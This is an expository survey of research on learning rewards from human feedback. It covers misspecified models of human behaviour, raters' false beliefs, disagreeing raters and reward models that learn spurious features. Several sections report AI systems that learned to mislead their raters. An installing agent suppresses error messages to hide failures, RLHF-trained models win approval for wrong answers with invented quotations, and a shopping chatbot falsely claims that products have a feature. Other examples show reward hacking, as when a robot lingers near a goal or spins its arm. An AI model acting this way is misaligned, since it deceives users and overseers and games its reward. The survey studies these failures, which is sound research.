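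The same ambiguity arises when a system influences the people it learns from. If people buy a product after seeing an advertisement, the sales could mean that they like the product or that the advertisement manipulated them.

A learner can also try to learn the planner from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, used demonstrations across many similar tasks to learn a person's biases. Armstrong and Mindermann write that this kind of learning is possible if we assume either that the person is close to noisily rational or that the learner has examples from which to learn the planner directly. According to Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Shah's group concluded that learning biases without prior knowledge is difficult. Chan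 and colleagues add that the benefit over assuming Boltzmann rationality was very limited, which Shah's group attributed to a neural network being a less reliable planner than an exact algorithm.

### How much does a small error cost?

No behavioural model will ever be exact, so it matters whether a nearly correct model leads to a nearly correct reward. Hong and colleagues proved two theorems about this, one discouraging and one encouraging. They represent the reward as a list of numbers θ, and the learner picks the θ that makes the observed actions most probable under its assumed model. They measure the error in the model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's true policy and the assumed one, and the error in the reward by the squared distance between the inferred θ and the true one.

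The discouraging theorem applies when actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any data and any limit on the divergence, however small, there is a possible person who stays within that limit in every state and whose most likely actions are the ones observed. Yet the learner's squared error about this person's reward is more than half the largest possible.

In an example from Hong and colleagues, an action is a number between 0 and 1. High numbers earn more if θ is near 1, and low numbers earn more if θ is near 0. The person is Boltzmann-rational except that, when θ is near 0, they vastly overrate actions extremely close to 1. The learner sees a single action, at 1, and infers that θ is near 1 when it is near 0. Because this error affects such a small interval, the true and assumed policies are almost the same.

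Hong and colleagues reasonably consider this unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to lie exactly where the data fall while nearly identical actions remain improbable. If the interval is narrow enough, the person will rarely choose an action inside it, so the data are unusual even for them.

The encouraging theorem gives an upper limit on the average error:

E‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/*c*) E[KL(π\* ‖ π̃)]

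Here θ̃ is the inferred reward, θ\* is the true reward, π\* is the person's policy, and π̃ is the assumed policy. The left side averages over the datasets the person might produce, and the right side averages over the states they visit. Halving the divergence halves the upper bound on the squared error.

The theorem requires both policies to be strongly log-concave in θ; that is, the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against θ, must bend downwards everywhere with a curvature of at least *c*. Roughly, if raising θ has made an action less attractive, raising it further cannot make the action attractive again. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets even better. Hong and colleagues found that simple tasks can break this condition. In a three-by-three grid, moving up from the centre is best when θ is below 4 or above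 6, but not in between.

Even when the condition holds, the limit can be too loose to be useful. If the choice of coffee route is treated as a single decision and the rug penalty lies between 0 and 5, the curvature is smallest, at 0.022, where the person almost always takes the same route, so 2/*c* is about 89. The divergence between the short-sighted person and the assumed model is 0.49, so the theorem allows a squared error of up to 44, although the squared error cannot exceed 25 for penalties in this range. The actual squared error, from inferring a penalty of 0.96 instead of 3, is 4.2.

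Hong and colleagues also derived limits on how much divergence particular biases can cause. If the person has wrong beliefs about the dynamics, the divergence is at most 2*kR*/(1 − γ)² times the error in their transition probabilities, where *k* is the number of actions, *R* is the largest reward and γ is the discount factor. With five actions, rewards of up to 4 and a discount factor of 0.98, as in the paper's gridworld tests, the multiplier is 100,000. If the discount factor is wrong, the divergence is at most 2*kR*/((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ\*)) times the difference between the true and assumed values.

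Their experiments gave better results than these limits guarantee. In three gridworlds, a simulated person could walk to a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer place worth 1, while avoiding lava. The person went in an unintended direction on 30 percent of moves. Some simulated people underestimated this risk and favoured the goal too strongly, and others discounted future rewards too steeply and favoured the nearer place. The learner tried to infer the value of the goal, assuming they had neither bias. Small divergences led to small errors, and the errors grew less than proportionally as the divergence increased.

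The researchers found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's position. Some simulated players misjudged the engines' power, and others had not finished learning the game. The researchers then collected flights from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a policy to imitate these flights and treated it as the true human policy. As they moved the learner's model of the player in stages from near-optimal play towards this policy, the error in the inferred position fell. The test shows that improving the model helps, but the researchers already had the correct model to move towards.

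### Why the guarantees disagree

Skalse and Abate asked a stricter question. They wanted to know which errors in a behavioural model are harmless whatever the true reward is. One standard requires the inferred reward to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, and the other requires it to rank all policies in the same order. They proved exactly which errors each model tolerates, assuming otherwise unlimited data:

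| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best actions most often | A wrong β only |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong α only |

The coffee example shows why Boltzmann rationality tolerates a wrong β. For a person who goes round on four mornings out of five, the inferred penalty was 3.1 with β = 1 and 2.4 with β = 2, and going round is the best choice under either penalty. The short-sighted person is outside the permitted range because their most frequent choice is not the best one.

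None of the three models is robust to even a small error in the discount factor or the dynamics. This follows from potential shaping, which moves reward from one step to another without changing behaviour. Suppose the person's discount factor is 0.9 and the learner assumes 0.89. The learner can find a reward that explains the person's choices, then add 0.89 × (−200) = −178 to the reward for stepping onto the rug and 200 to the reward for stepping off it at the desk. With a discount factor of 0.89 the changes cancel, so the new reward fits just as well. With the true discount factor they add −178 + 0.9 × 200 = 2 to the return from crossing, which is enough to make crossing look better than going round when it is really worse by 1.29. A larger potential would make the error larger. Wrong dynamics cause a similar problem, because a learner can move reward between outcomes so that the changes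 cancel under the assumed probabilities but not under the real ones.

Hong and colleagues are more optimistic than Skalse and Abate, but their results are compatible. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, the learner infers a single number, such as the value of a goal or the position of a landing pad. Their theorems also assume that the data would identify the true reward if the behavioural model were correct. Such a learner cannot add −178 to one step and 200 to another. Skalse and Abate allow the reward to be any function of the state, the action and the next state, and require a guarantee for every reward consistent with the behaviour.

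The two groups also measure error differently. Hong and colleagues use the distance between reward parameters, which Skalse and Abate criticise because it doesn't reliably show whether two rewards lead to the same behaviour. For example, crossing the rug is best with a penalty of 1.6 and going round it is best with a penalty of 1.8, while penalties as far apart as 3 and 200 lead to the same route. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that a small difference in the reward would cause a large loss in some environments. They chose the measure because nobody knows in advance where a developer will use the reward.

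Hong's results are therefore most relevant to a developer who estimates a few weights on well-chosen features. A neural network that can represent almost any reward is closer to the case that Skalse and Abate analyse. Their theorems show that fitting the behaviour does not prevent such a network from learning a bad reward, but they do not show that it will learn one.

### Known and unknown biases

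Chan and colleagues simulated and compared many kinds of bias. They started from the Bellman equation, which computes the value of a state from the next reward and the discounted value of what follows, and changed one part of it at a time. Changing the transition probabilities produced optimists, pessimists and people who overestimate their control. Changing the rewards produced people who fear losses more than they value gains, and changing the discounting produced several kinds of short-sightedness. They then generated behaviour in 20 small random environments, and a learner used Bayes' rule to infer which of 64 possible rewards had produced it.

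A learner that wrongly assumed the human was Boltzmann-rational could end up worse off than if it had ignored the human's behaviour, because it gave the true reward less probability than it did before seeing any evidence.

When the learner knew the exact bias, however, it often learned more from biased people than from rational ones, because a rational person may behave the same way under many different rewards. Every type of bias except loss aversion had at least one strength at which the learner did better than with a perfectly rational person.

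In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into the next lane whatever their preference for speed, so the learner gained only 0.004 nats of information about the reward. Identifying the reward with certainty would take ln 4, or 1.39 nats. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and the learner gained 0.70 nats.

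Learners given the type of bias but not its strength also did much better in many cases than those that assumed Boltzmann rationality. Even confusing two kinds of short-sightedness, a fixed planning horizon and steep discounting, was better than ignoring short-sightedness. These simulations suggest that an approximate model can be useful even without a general guarantee. But the learner had only a few possible rewards to choose from, and the researchers chose which bias it modeled.

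### Options the person never considered

Jeon and colleagues warned that a learner has to guess which alternatives a demonstrator had in mind. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) studied what happens when the learner guesses wrong. In their example, a shop sells two packs of peanuts, and a shopper notices only the expensive one in flashy packaging and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packs concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

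The researchers tested such errors in four gridworlds containing lava and a goal worth 2. A simulated person picked the best path from one set of options, while the robot assumed that they had chosen from another. The researchers then measured regret, the reward that the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real options. They ran 24 tests for each kind of error, and the median regret was zero for every kind. The averages differed greatly:

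- When the person's options included the best path, the average regret was close to zero, and the error helped about as often as it hurt.
- When the best path was missing from the person's options but the robot's set contained all of those options, the average regret was 0.23.
- When the best path was missing and the person also had options that the robot did not know about, the average was 2.06 and the worst case was 24.7.

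In the third case, the robot can infer the opposite of the person's actual preferences. One simulated person had only two paths available, both poor, and picked the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumed the person could have chosen other paths, all of them shorter and with even less lava, so it inferred that the person liked long paths and lava.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should assume the person chose from a large set of options. If that set contains everything the person considered, it usually contains something worse than what they chose, so the robot will not mistake their choice for the worst option available. This protection does not apply when the person considered only one option, like the shopper who noticed only one pack of peanuts.

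Natural habits of thought can cause the same error. In another test, the simulated person considered only paths that end at the goal, as people tend to do when they hear the word "goal". The robot also considered paths that avoid the lava and never reach the goal. It inferred a badly wrong reward, with a regret of 0.67.

### Mistaken beliefs about the environment

People can also choose badly because they misunderstand how the environment works. A person who wrongly believes the rug is slippery will walk round it, and a learner that does not allow for the false belief will infer that they dislike the rug. *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026) tested whether beliefs like this affect the feedback people give.

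The researchers asked 211 people, mostly students, to help an elf called Elfie plan a route to a cookie without falling into holes. Everyone first saw both a grassy landscape and an icy one, and was then randomly assigned to one of them. Later the researchers told each person, again at random, either that the ground was stable or that it was so slippery that Elfie might slide off a cliff edge. The goal stayed the same, and participants never saw Elfie carry out a plan, so they could not find out whether the ground was really slippery.

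The participants gave feedback in three ways. They chose between two routes, corrected a proposed route by dragging points on it, and interrupted a plan by placing obstacles that forced Elfie to find another way. For each kind of feedback, the researchers measured whether the resulting routes were closer to the best routes for stable ground or for slippery ground.

In both landscapes, telling people that the ground was safe instead of dangerous shifted their feedback by about one standard deviation towards the routes that suit stable ground. The researchers also asked people how likely Elfie was to slip, and estimated that the change in this belief accounted for 0.46 standard deviations of the shift. It did not explain the rest. A single rating may not have captured everything people believed, and some participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted, although the instructions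 described the ground and did not recommend a route.

The researchers found no significant difference between the three kinds of feedback, so replacing comparisons with corrections would probably not remove the problem. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect from another human study, where changing people's beliefs about what an agent could do changed which behaviour they preferred.

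Shaheen and colleagues did not train a reward model on the feedback, so their study does not show how large the error in an inferred reward would be. Their instructions were also blunter than most real misunderstandings. Watching the agent might correct some of people's false beliefs, but a cautious person may stop the agent before it tries the step that would prove them wrong. Some methods estimate a person's beliefs and reward together, but they face the same difficulty as Alice's observer, because someone who avoids a cliff edge may dislike the edge or may think it is slippery.

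## What do ratings measure besides the intended goal?

People rate an AI system not only on whether it achieved what they wanted, but also on what they expect to happen next and what they believe happened out of their sight. When many people rate the same system, they may want different things. The usual behavioural models leave all of this out, so the inferred reward is wrong in predictable ways. It tends to favour being close to success, looking successful, or winning the most votes.

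### Means taken as ends

Suppose Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, point out that an assistant should cook more vegetables if she enjoys them, but look for a healthier ice cream if she doesn't.

A state can be worth choosing for its immediate reward or for its value, which also includes later rewards. The standard method for learning from people's choices between video clips assumes that they add up the rewards inside each clip and ignore what comes next. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, describes a robot on a grid that earns a reward only for reaching a treasure in the corner. If the robot doesn't reach the treasure in either of two clips, both have a total reward of zero, so the method predicts that people will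 choose at random. But people would prefer the clip in which the robot heads towards the treasure. The learner can fit that preference only by assigning rewards to the squares near the treasure.

Rewarding progress is harmless under potential shaping because the extra rewards cancel out. In Van Roy's example they do not, so a robot can collect an extra reward at every step by waiting beside the treasure.

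Marklund and colleagues call this error the conflation of reward and value. An inferred reward r̂ has a degree of conflation *w*, between 0 and 1, if it satisfies the following equation apart from its scale and zero point:

r̂ = (1 − *w*)*r* + *wV*

Here *r* is the true reward, and *V* is the value of each state under the best policy, measured relative to that policy's long-run average reward. At *w* = 1, the learner completely mistakes value for reward.

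Their main example has three states:

- The common state earns 0. An agent that tries to move on succeeds with probability ε at each step, and otherwise remains where it is.
- The intermediate state earns −1. The agent can stay there or move straight to the final state.
- The final state earns *M*, after which the agent returns to the common state.

Take *M* = 100 and ε = 0.01. An agent that always moves on spends 100 steps on average in the common state and one step in each of the others. It therefore earns 99 points every 102 steps, or 0.97 per step, which is the best possible average. An agent that stays in the intermediate state earns −1 per step, which is the worst. Two mistaken rewards reverse this order:

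| Reward per step, on average | Always moving on | Staying in the intermediate state |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.97 | −1 |
| True reward, but with 5 for the intermediate state | 1.03 | 5 |
| Value in place of reward | 1.92 | 97.06 |

The last row sets the common state to zero. The intermediate state then scores 97.06 and the final state 99.03, because an agent in the intermediate state is one step away from 100 points. The agent can collect 97.06 at every step by staying in the intermediate state, but it can reach the final state only about once in a hundred steps.

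Much less conflation causes the same failure. With these numbers, staying becomes the better choice once the degree of conflation exceeds about 2 percent. At 3 percent, the intermediate state has an inferred reward of 1.94 instead of −1, while an agent that always moves on earns an average of 1.00.

Marklund and colleagues proved three theorems about this problem. One is that in the three-state example, any fixed degree of conflation, however small, makes the worst policy look best if *M* is large enough and ε is small enough. Another shows how conflation arises. Suppose people compare single steps from the same state, and judge each step by its reward plus the value of the state it leads to. If the comparisons link all the states, the standard method with unlimited data learns the value function, up to a constant, instead of the reward. The remaining theorem applies this result to the three-state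 example, where a policy that is optimal under the learned reward will stay in the intermediate state whenever *M* exceeds a threshold, which is only 1.01 when ε = 0.01.

In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, and the game ends when the player completes the level. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent that other researchers trained on a learned reward. It climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. They also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. A reward learned from their transcripts might count each short success. Because a cured patient would stop coming, the AI therapist could then score best by repeating one-minute exercises forever.

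The same reasoning could apply to switching a system off. If people want it to shut down, they will favour steps towards shutdown. A system that earns reward for those steps might keep taking them without ever shutting down.

The theorems about severe failure cover only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect trouble wherever an agent can rarely revisit the states people care about most but can linger in states that only lead to them. They acknowledge that a real learned reward is unlikely to be an exact blend of reward and value. Clip length also matters, because longer clips contain more of the actual rewards, and the standard method then learns a mixture.

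Van Roy's remedy is to score each clip by its rewards plus the value of its last state, and to learn both from people's choices. This works only if the comparisons are varied. When people choose between single steps from the same state, their choices depend only on the values of the two next states and give no direct information about reward. Even 2 percent conflation can be too much, so a remedy that only approximately separates means from ends may not be enough.

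### Raters who see only part of what happened

A rater can also be wrong about what has already happened. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) recounts an early experiment in which people watched video of a simulated robot hand. They sometimes believed the hand was grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball, so they gave positive feedback to the wrong behaviour.

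Lang and colleagues analysed what a policy learns from such feedback. In their model, the rater sees observations *o* instead of the full trajectory *s*, and forms a belief B(*s*′ | *o*) about how likely each trajectory *s*′ is, given those observations. The rater then follows the Boltzmann formula, but judges by the average return under this belief. If each state always produces the same observation, a learner that ignores the difference infers

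G_obs(*s*) = Σ B(*s*′ | *o*) G(*s*′)

where G is the true return and the sum runs over all trajectories. G_obs is the return as it looks to the human, and training on the inferred reward makes it as large as possible.

The main example is an AI agent that installs software while the rater reads a log. The agent has installed some graphics drivers and can try to install CUDA, a toolkit that needs them. Skipping this step earns a reward of 0, and a failed attempt that appears in the log earns −5. The agent can also add a command that suppresses error messages. A hidden failure earns −6, because people dislike the concealment as well as the failure. A successful installation produces the same log with or without this command.

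When the log contains no message about CUDA, the rater doesn't know whether the agent skipped the step or hid a failure. If the rater considers both equally likely, the missing message scores −3, the average of 0 for a skipped step and −6 for a hidden failure. An honest error message scores −5, so the agent learns to suppress errors. It stops doing so only if the rater thinks the chance of a hidden failure is above 5/6, or about 83 percent, because a missing message then scores below −5.

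Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The policy that RLHF favours shows deceptive inflation if it looks better to the rater than a truly optimal policy does and, on average, makes the rater overestimate its return by more. The definition does not require intent to deceive. In the example, the rater overestimates each hidden failure by 3 points.

Suspicion causes a different problem. Suppose the installation succeeds only one time in ten, so the best policy is to skip it. A rater who is 90 percent sure that silence means a hidden failure will value an honest, empty log at −5.4. The agent then learns to attempt the installation and log the result, since even an error message looks better to the rater than silence. This is overjustification, in which a policy reduces the rater's underestimation of it but performs worse than the best policy. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral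 student who spends the whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

"When Your AIs Deceive You" proves that if each state always produces the same observation, and RLHF favours a policy that is not truly optimal over one that is, the favoured policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. A policy's apparent return equals its true return plus the average overestimation minus the average underestimation. The favoured policy has a higher apparent return than the optimal one but a lower true return, so it must increase the overestimation (deceptive inflation), reduce the underestimation (overjustification) or do both.

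The theorem does not establish how often RLHF favours a bad policy or how serious the mistake is. The error would disappear if the rater knew exactly which policy had produced the log and reasoned perfectly about it, but Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic. They also note that direct preference optimisation has the same problem.

The proposed remedy is to tell the learner what the rater saw and believed. If a rater approves of a robot hand because they think it has grasped the ball, the learner can attribute the approval to grasping rather than to the hand's actual position. The reward can still be uncertain, because the rater's choices reveal only the average reward over the trajectories they consider possible. Any change to the reward that keeps all those averages the same fits the choices equally well. For example, a successful installation looks the same to the rater with or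 without error suppression, so a reward function could give a huge reward to success with suppression and a correspondingly low one to success without it, and still fit the rater's choices.

Lang and colleagues tested the remedy with simulated raters in four cases, two about installing CUDA and two about a similar installation task. Ordinary RLHF missed the optimal policy in all four. A learner that knew the rater's beliefs found it in three, but the researchers attribute one of these successes to luck, because their theory predicted that some uncertainty about the return would remain in that case too. In another example, some rewards that fitted the feedback led to policies even worse than the one ordinary RLHF would favour. The researchers also proved that when no such uncertainty remains, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return.

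Nobody could write down a real person's beliefs about every possible trajectory. Lang and Forré therefore assume that people think in terms of a limited number of features, such as whether the hand has grasped the ball, and that the return is a weighted sum of these features. If the rater's beliefs about the features vary enough from one observation to another, their feedback determines the return. The learner can use a richer set of features than the rater's, provided that a linear formula translates that set into the rater's own in a way that matches their beliefs. Lang and Forré suggest adapting the internal representations of large AI models to provide this richer set, but they have not yet tried it.

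### Experiments on misleading answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing to real people. The study used two tasks with independently checkable answers. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

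The researchers trained models with about 7 billion parameters using PPO. For the questions, they tried one reward model that imitated human judgements of such arguments and another trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for the problem, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

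The researchers then hired 35 people with experience of reading and question-answering and 10 students who could program in Python. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program, and they earned more for correct judgements. They did not know whether the output came from the model before or after RLHF. The sample contained 250 questions for each task.

| Setting | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after RLHF |
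|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators' approval rose after RLHF, although the outputs were hardly more correct. Carelessness does not seem to be the reason, since evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. Before RLHF, the question-answering model often contradicted itself when it argued for a wrong answer. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent, and its invented quotations and statistics were more persuasive. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that evaluators found hard to read. Its faulty programs could pass every test an evaluator thought of, while the earlier model's faulty programs usually failed the first one.

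Wen and colleagues presented this as an unintended result of ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that description. They found that the training code cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 percent of the questions became unanswerable, and that the reward model did not see the passage. A model trained this way can learn only to sound right. When they repeated the training, the model answered with the same letter about 98 percent of the time, whatever the question.

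Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general reward model, a newer language model, the full passages and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, instead of staying near 50 percent. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but it did not fall as the reward rose, which it had done in the original setup. The shortened passages therefore explain most of the lost accuracy, but they may not be the only reason for the original result. The programming task had a milder version of the same fault, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut short.

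The original researchers replied that they had limited the information deliberately, since real evaluators can't check everything either. But their paper did not mention the shortened passages, and a developer who noticed such a fault would normally fix it. Chandna and colleagues corrected only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. The experiment still shows that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models. It is weak evidence that well-run RLHF has this effect, but it illustrates the mechanism that Lang and colleagues describe. A grader that can't see the passage can only reward how convincing an argument looks.

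Chandna and colleagues accept that such incentives exist, and they say that deployed systems trained on user feedback have already learned to mislead people. Users who ask for advice are especially vulnerable because they usually rate it before they know how it turned out. They have to predict the outcome, and the advice itself influences their prediction.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained a shopping chatbot on ratings given straight after each conversation. The chatbot could see the details of three products, and a simulated customer had to ask about them. Buying nothing had a benefit of 0 to the customer, and buying a product without a feature they needed had a benefit of −1. The benefit of a suitable product was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. During training, satisfaction rose steadily while the true benefit to customers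 fell below zero. In one case, the chatbot told a customer who wanted 8K resolution that two of the products had it, when none did.

To fix this, the researchers simulated what would happen after the purchase and showed the rater this outcome before asking for a rating. The simulation did not depend on the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot could no longer improve its score by raising false hopes. With this change, both satisfaction and true benefit rose during training. The raters in training were language models, but the method also improved both measures in an online study with real people. The method requires a simulation accurate enough to reveal a bad outcome, which is easier to build for a list of product features than for medical or career advice.

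*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80 percent of a model's answers received the highest rating, an increase of 48 percent. In a shopping task, the model also produced more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with technically true statements).

### Raters who want different things

Raters who see everything and judge only what they care about can still mislead a learner if they care about different things. Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer answer A to answer B by 1 point, and 40 percent prefer B by 10 points. On average, B is better by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4 points. But if all raters reliably pick their favourite, A wins 60 percent of the comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives A a reward that is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, higher than B's. With τ = 0.1, training would turn an even split between the answers into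 98 percent A.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the missing information hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's choices but the reward model doesn't receive. In this case it is the rater's identity, but it could also be a passing mood or the instructions that a particular group of raters received. In their example, a company trains a chatbot to advise on college admissions and asks its users whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer other content. The chatbot learns to leave the grant out, although poorer students may depend on it to afford college.

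More data would not solve the problem. If the 40 percent preferred B by only 0.1 points instead of 10, they would make the same choices, but A would now be better on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that no method that learns only from such comparisons can always rank the options by their average benefit.

Mistakes would help here, as they do when a learner has a single rater. If the raters in the example followed the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, those with a mild preference for A would often choose B by accident, while those with a strong preference for B would almost never choose A. A would then win only 44 percent of the comparisons, and the learner would correctly favour B. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that the fitted reward ranks options by average benefit if the hidden context acts like noise drawn independently for each option from the same distribution,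 under a mild condition on that distribution's shape. Most everyday inconsistency may be like this, but the Pell Grant case is not, because the grant matters far more to one group than to another.

With more than two options, the fitted reward follows a voting rule called the Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues define an option's Borda count as the average probability that a rater prefers it to the other options. They proved that if raters compare all pairs equally often, the Bradley-Terry method ranks options by Borda count.

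The Borda count can pick a different winner than majority rule. Suppose 60 percent of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 40 percent rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60 percent of the time. B beats A only 40 percent of the time but always beats C, so B averages 70 percent and receives the highest reward. Without C in the data, A would receive the highest reward. Adding an answer to the comparisons can therefore change which answer the policy learns to give, even if no rater ranks the added answer first.

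Raters can also exploit this rule. If the 60 percent pretend to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40 percent and A wins. Voting theorists have long known about such tactics, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters who want to influence a model have the same incentive to misreport their preferences.

Their alternative, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one. In one version, the network produces a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every answer, and predicts that

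P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Another version assigns a probability to each of several fixed scores. In both, a wide spread indicates that people judge the answer by different standards. It doesn't indicate a shortage of data, and it would remain however many comparisons the developers collected.

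The researchers tested the method on a public dataset from Anthropic. In half the comparisons, raters had chosen the more helpful answer, and in the other half the more harmless one, but the reward model received no label showing which half a comparison came from. The researchers then tested the reward models on pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into producing harmful content. An ordinary reward model trained on all the data scored the harmful answer higher in 25 percent of pairs. One trained only on the harmlessness comparisons did so in 4 percent, but it was no better than chance at recognising helpful answers.

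The new method detected the conflict without any labels. In the version with means and standard deviations, the answers explained 89 percent of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77 percent for the harmlessness data, but only 53 percent for the combination. Detecting the conflict was not enough to prevent jailbreaks. Judged by their average scores, the new models ranked the harmful answer first slightly more often than the ordinary model did.

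The improvement came from judging each answer by the 1st percentile of its score distribution. Suppose a harmful answer has a mean score of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, because it is helpful but dangerous, and a refusal has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The harmful answer has the higher mean, but the refusal ranks higher under this rule because its 1st percentile is −0.2, compared with −2.7 for the harmful answer. With this rule, the version with fixed scores preferred the harmful answer in 13 percent of pairs. It recognised helpful answers 66 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for the ordinary model. The researchers tested only how the reward models ranked answers, and did not use the models to train a chatbot.

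Distributional preference learning cannot recover preference strength that people's choices never revealed, so the impossibility theorem still applies. It can show developers where raters disagree, but they still have to decide what to do about it. Judging answers by their worst scores suits jailbreaks, where one group of raters objects to real harm. The same rule could count against the Pell Grant information in the college chatbot example, because raters disagree about that answer too.

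## Why can an accurate reward model reward the wrong features?

Even if raters see everything that matters, want the same thing and make no mistakes, a reward model trained on their choices can reward the wrong feature. A feature that merely accompanies good outcomes in the data predicts those choices as well as the feature people care about. A model that rewards the first feature will look accurate until one appears without the other. Researchers call this error causal confusion.

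Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, describe a robot arm that should pick up a box large enough to store toys. Every comparison involves a large red box and a small blue one, and the person always prefers the large one. Suppose the reward model gives some points for a large box and some for a red box. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the comparisons determine the sum of these points but not how they divide between size and colour:

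| Points for large | Points for red | Predicted chance of choosing large red over small blue | Predicted chance of choosing large blue over small red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 12% |

Adding more comparisons of the same kind or testing the model on new ones from the same source would not help, because the large box would be red in those too. Even if one comparison in a hundred showed a large blue box and a small red one, a model that rewarded only redness would rank 99 percent of the pairs correctly. This is another case of partial identifiability, but it results from how the comparisons were selected, so a better selection can remove it.

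### Three robots with accurate reward models

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) gave an early controlled demonstration. In its three simulated tasks, a robot arm reaches for a target, feeds a patient with a spoon, or scratches an itch on a person's arm. Each task has a known true reward, which the researchers used instead of human raters to label the comparisons. In the main experiment the labels therefore contained no human error, and the reward model received all the information needed to infer the true reward.

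The researchers produced attempts of varying quality by taking a policy that already did the task well and replacing some of its actions with random ones. The reward model learned from 52,326 labelled pairs, but 324 attempts are enough to form that many. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, for a million steps each, and averaged the results over three runs.

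| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success rate after training on the learned reward | Success rate after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the worse policy got the higher learned reward, so reinforcement learning itself did not fail. In the feeding task, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 277 by that reward and −27 by the true reward, while the policy trained on the true reward scored 124 and 129, respectively.

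The feeding robot's reward should have fallen as the spoon got further from the mouth in any direction. Nearly all the attempts approached the mouth from the front, so the reward model learned to use the signed difference between the two positions instead of the distance. Suppose each centimetre subtracts one point. Both rules give −10 when the spoon is 10 centimetres in front of the mouth, and 0 when it is at the mouth. When the spoon is 10 centimetres behind the mouth, the correct rule gives −10 but the signed rule gives +10. The robot therefore moved the spoon towards the patient's head and even behind it.

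In the reaching task, fast-moving joints happened to correlate slightly with high reward in the attempts, so the reward model gave a small bonus for speed. The trained arm folded up and spun much faster than in any of the attempts, which turned the small bonus into a large score. The model had correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach, but it had no examples of an arm spinning at that speed. Optimisation tends to enlarge small errors like this because it moves the policy towards whatever the reward model overrates. The scratching robot also did not distinguish signed from absolute distance, and learned to turn the last section of its arm in circles near the itch.

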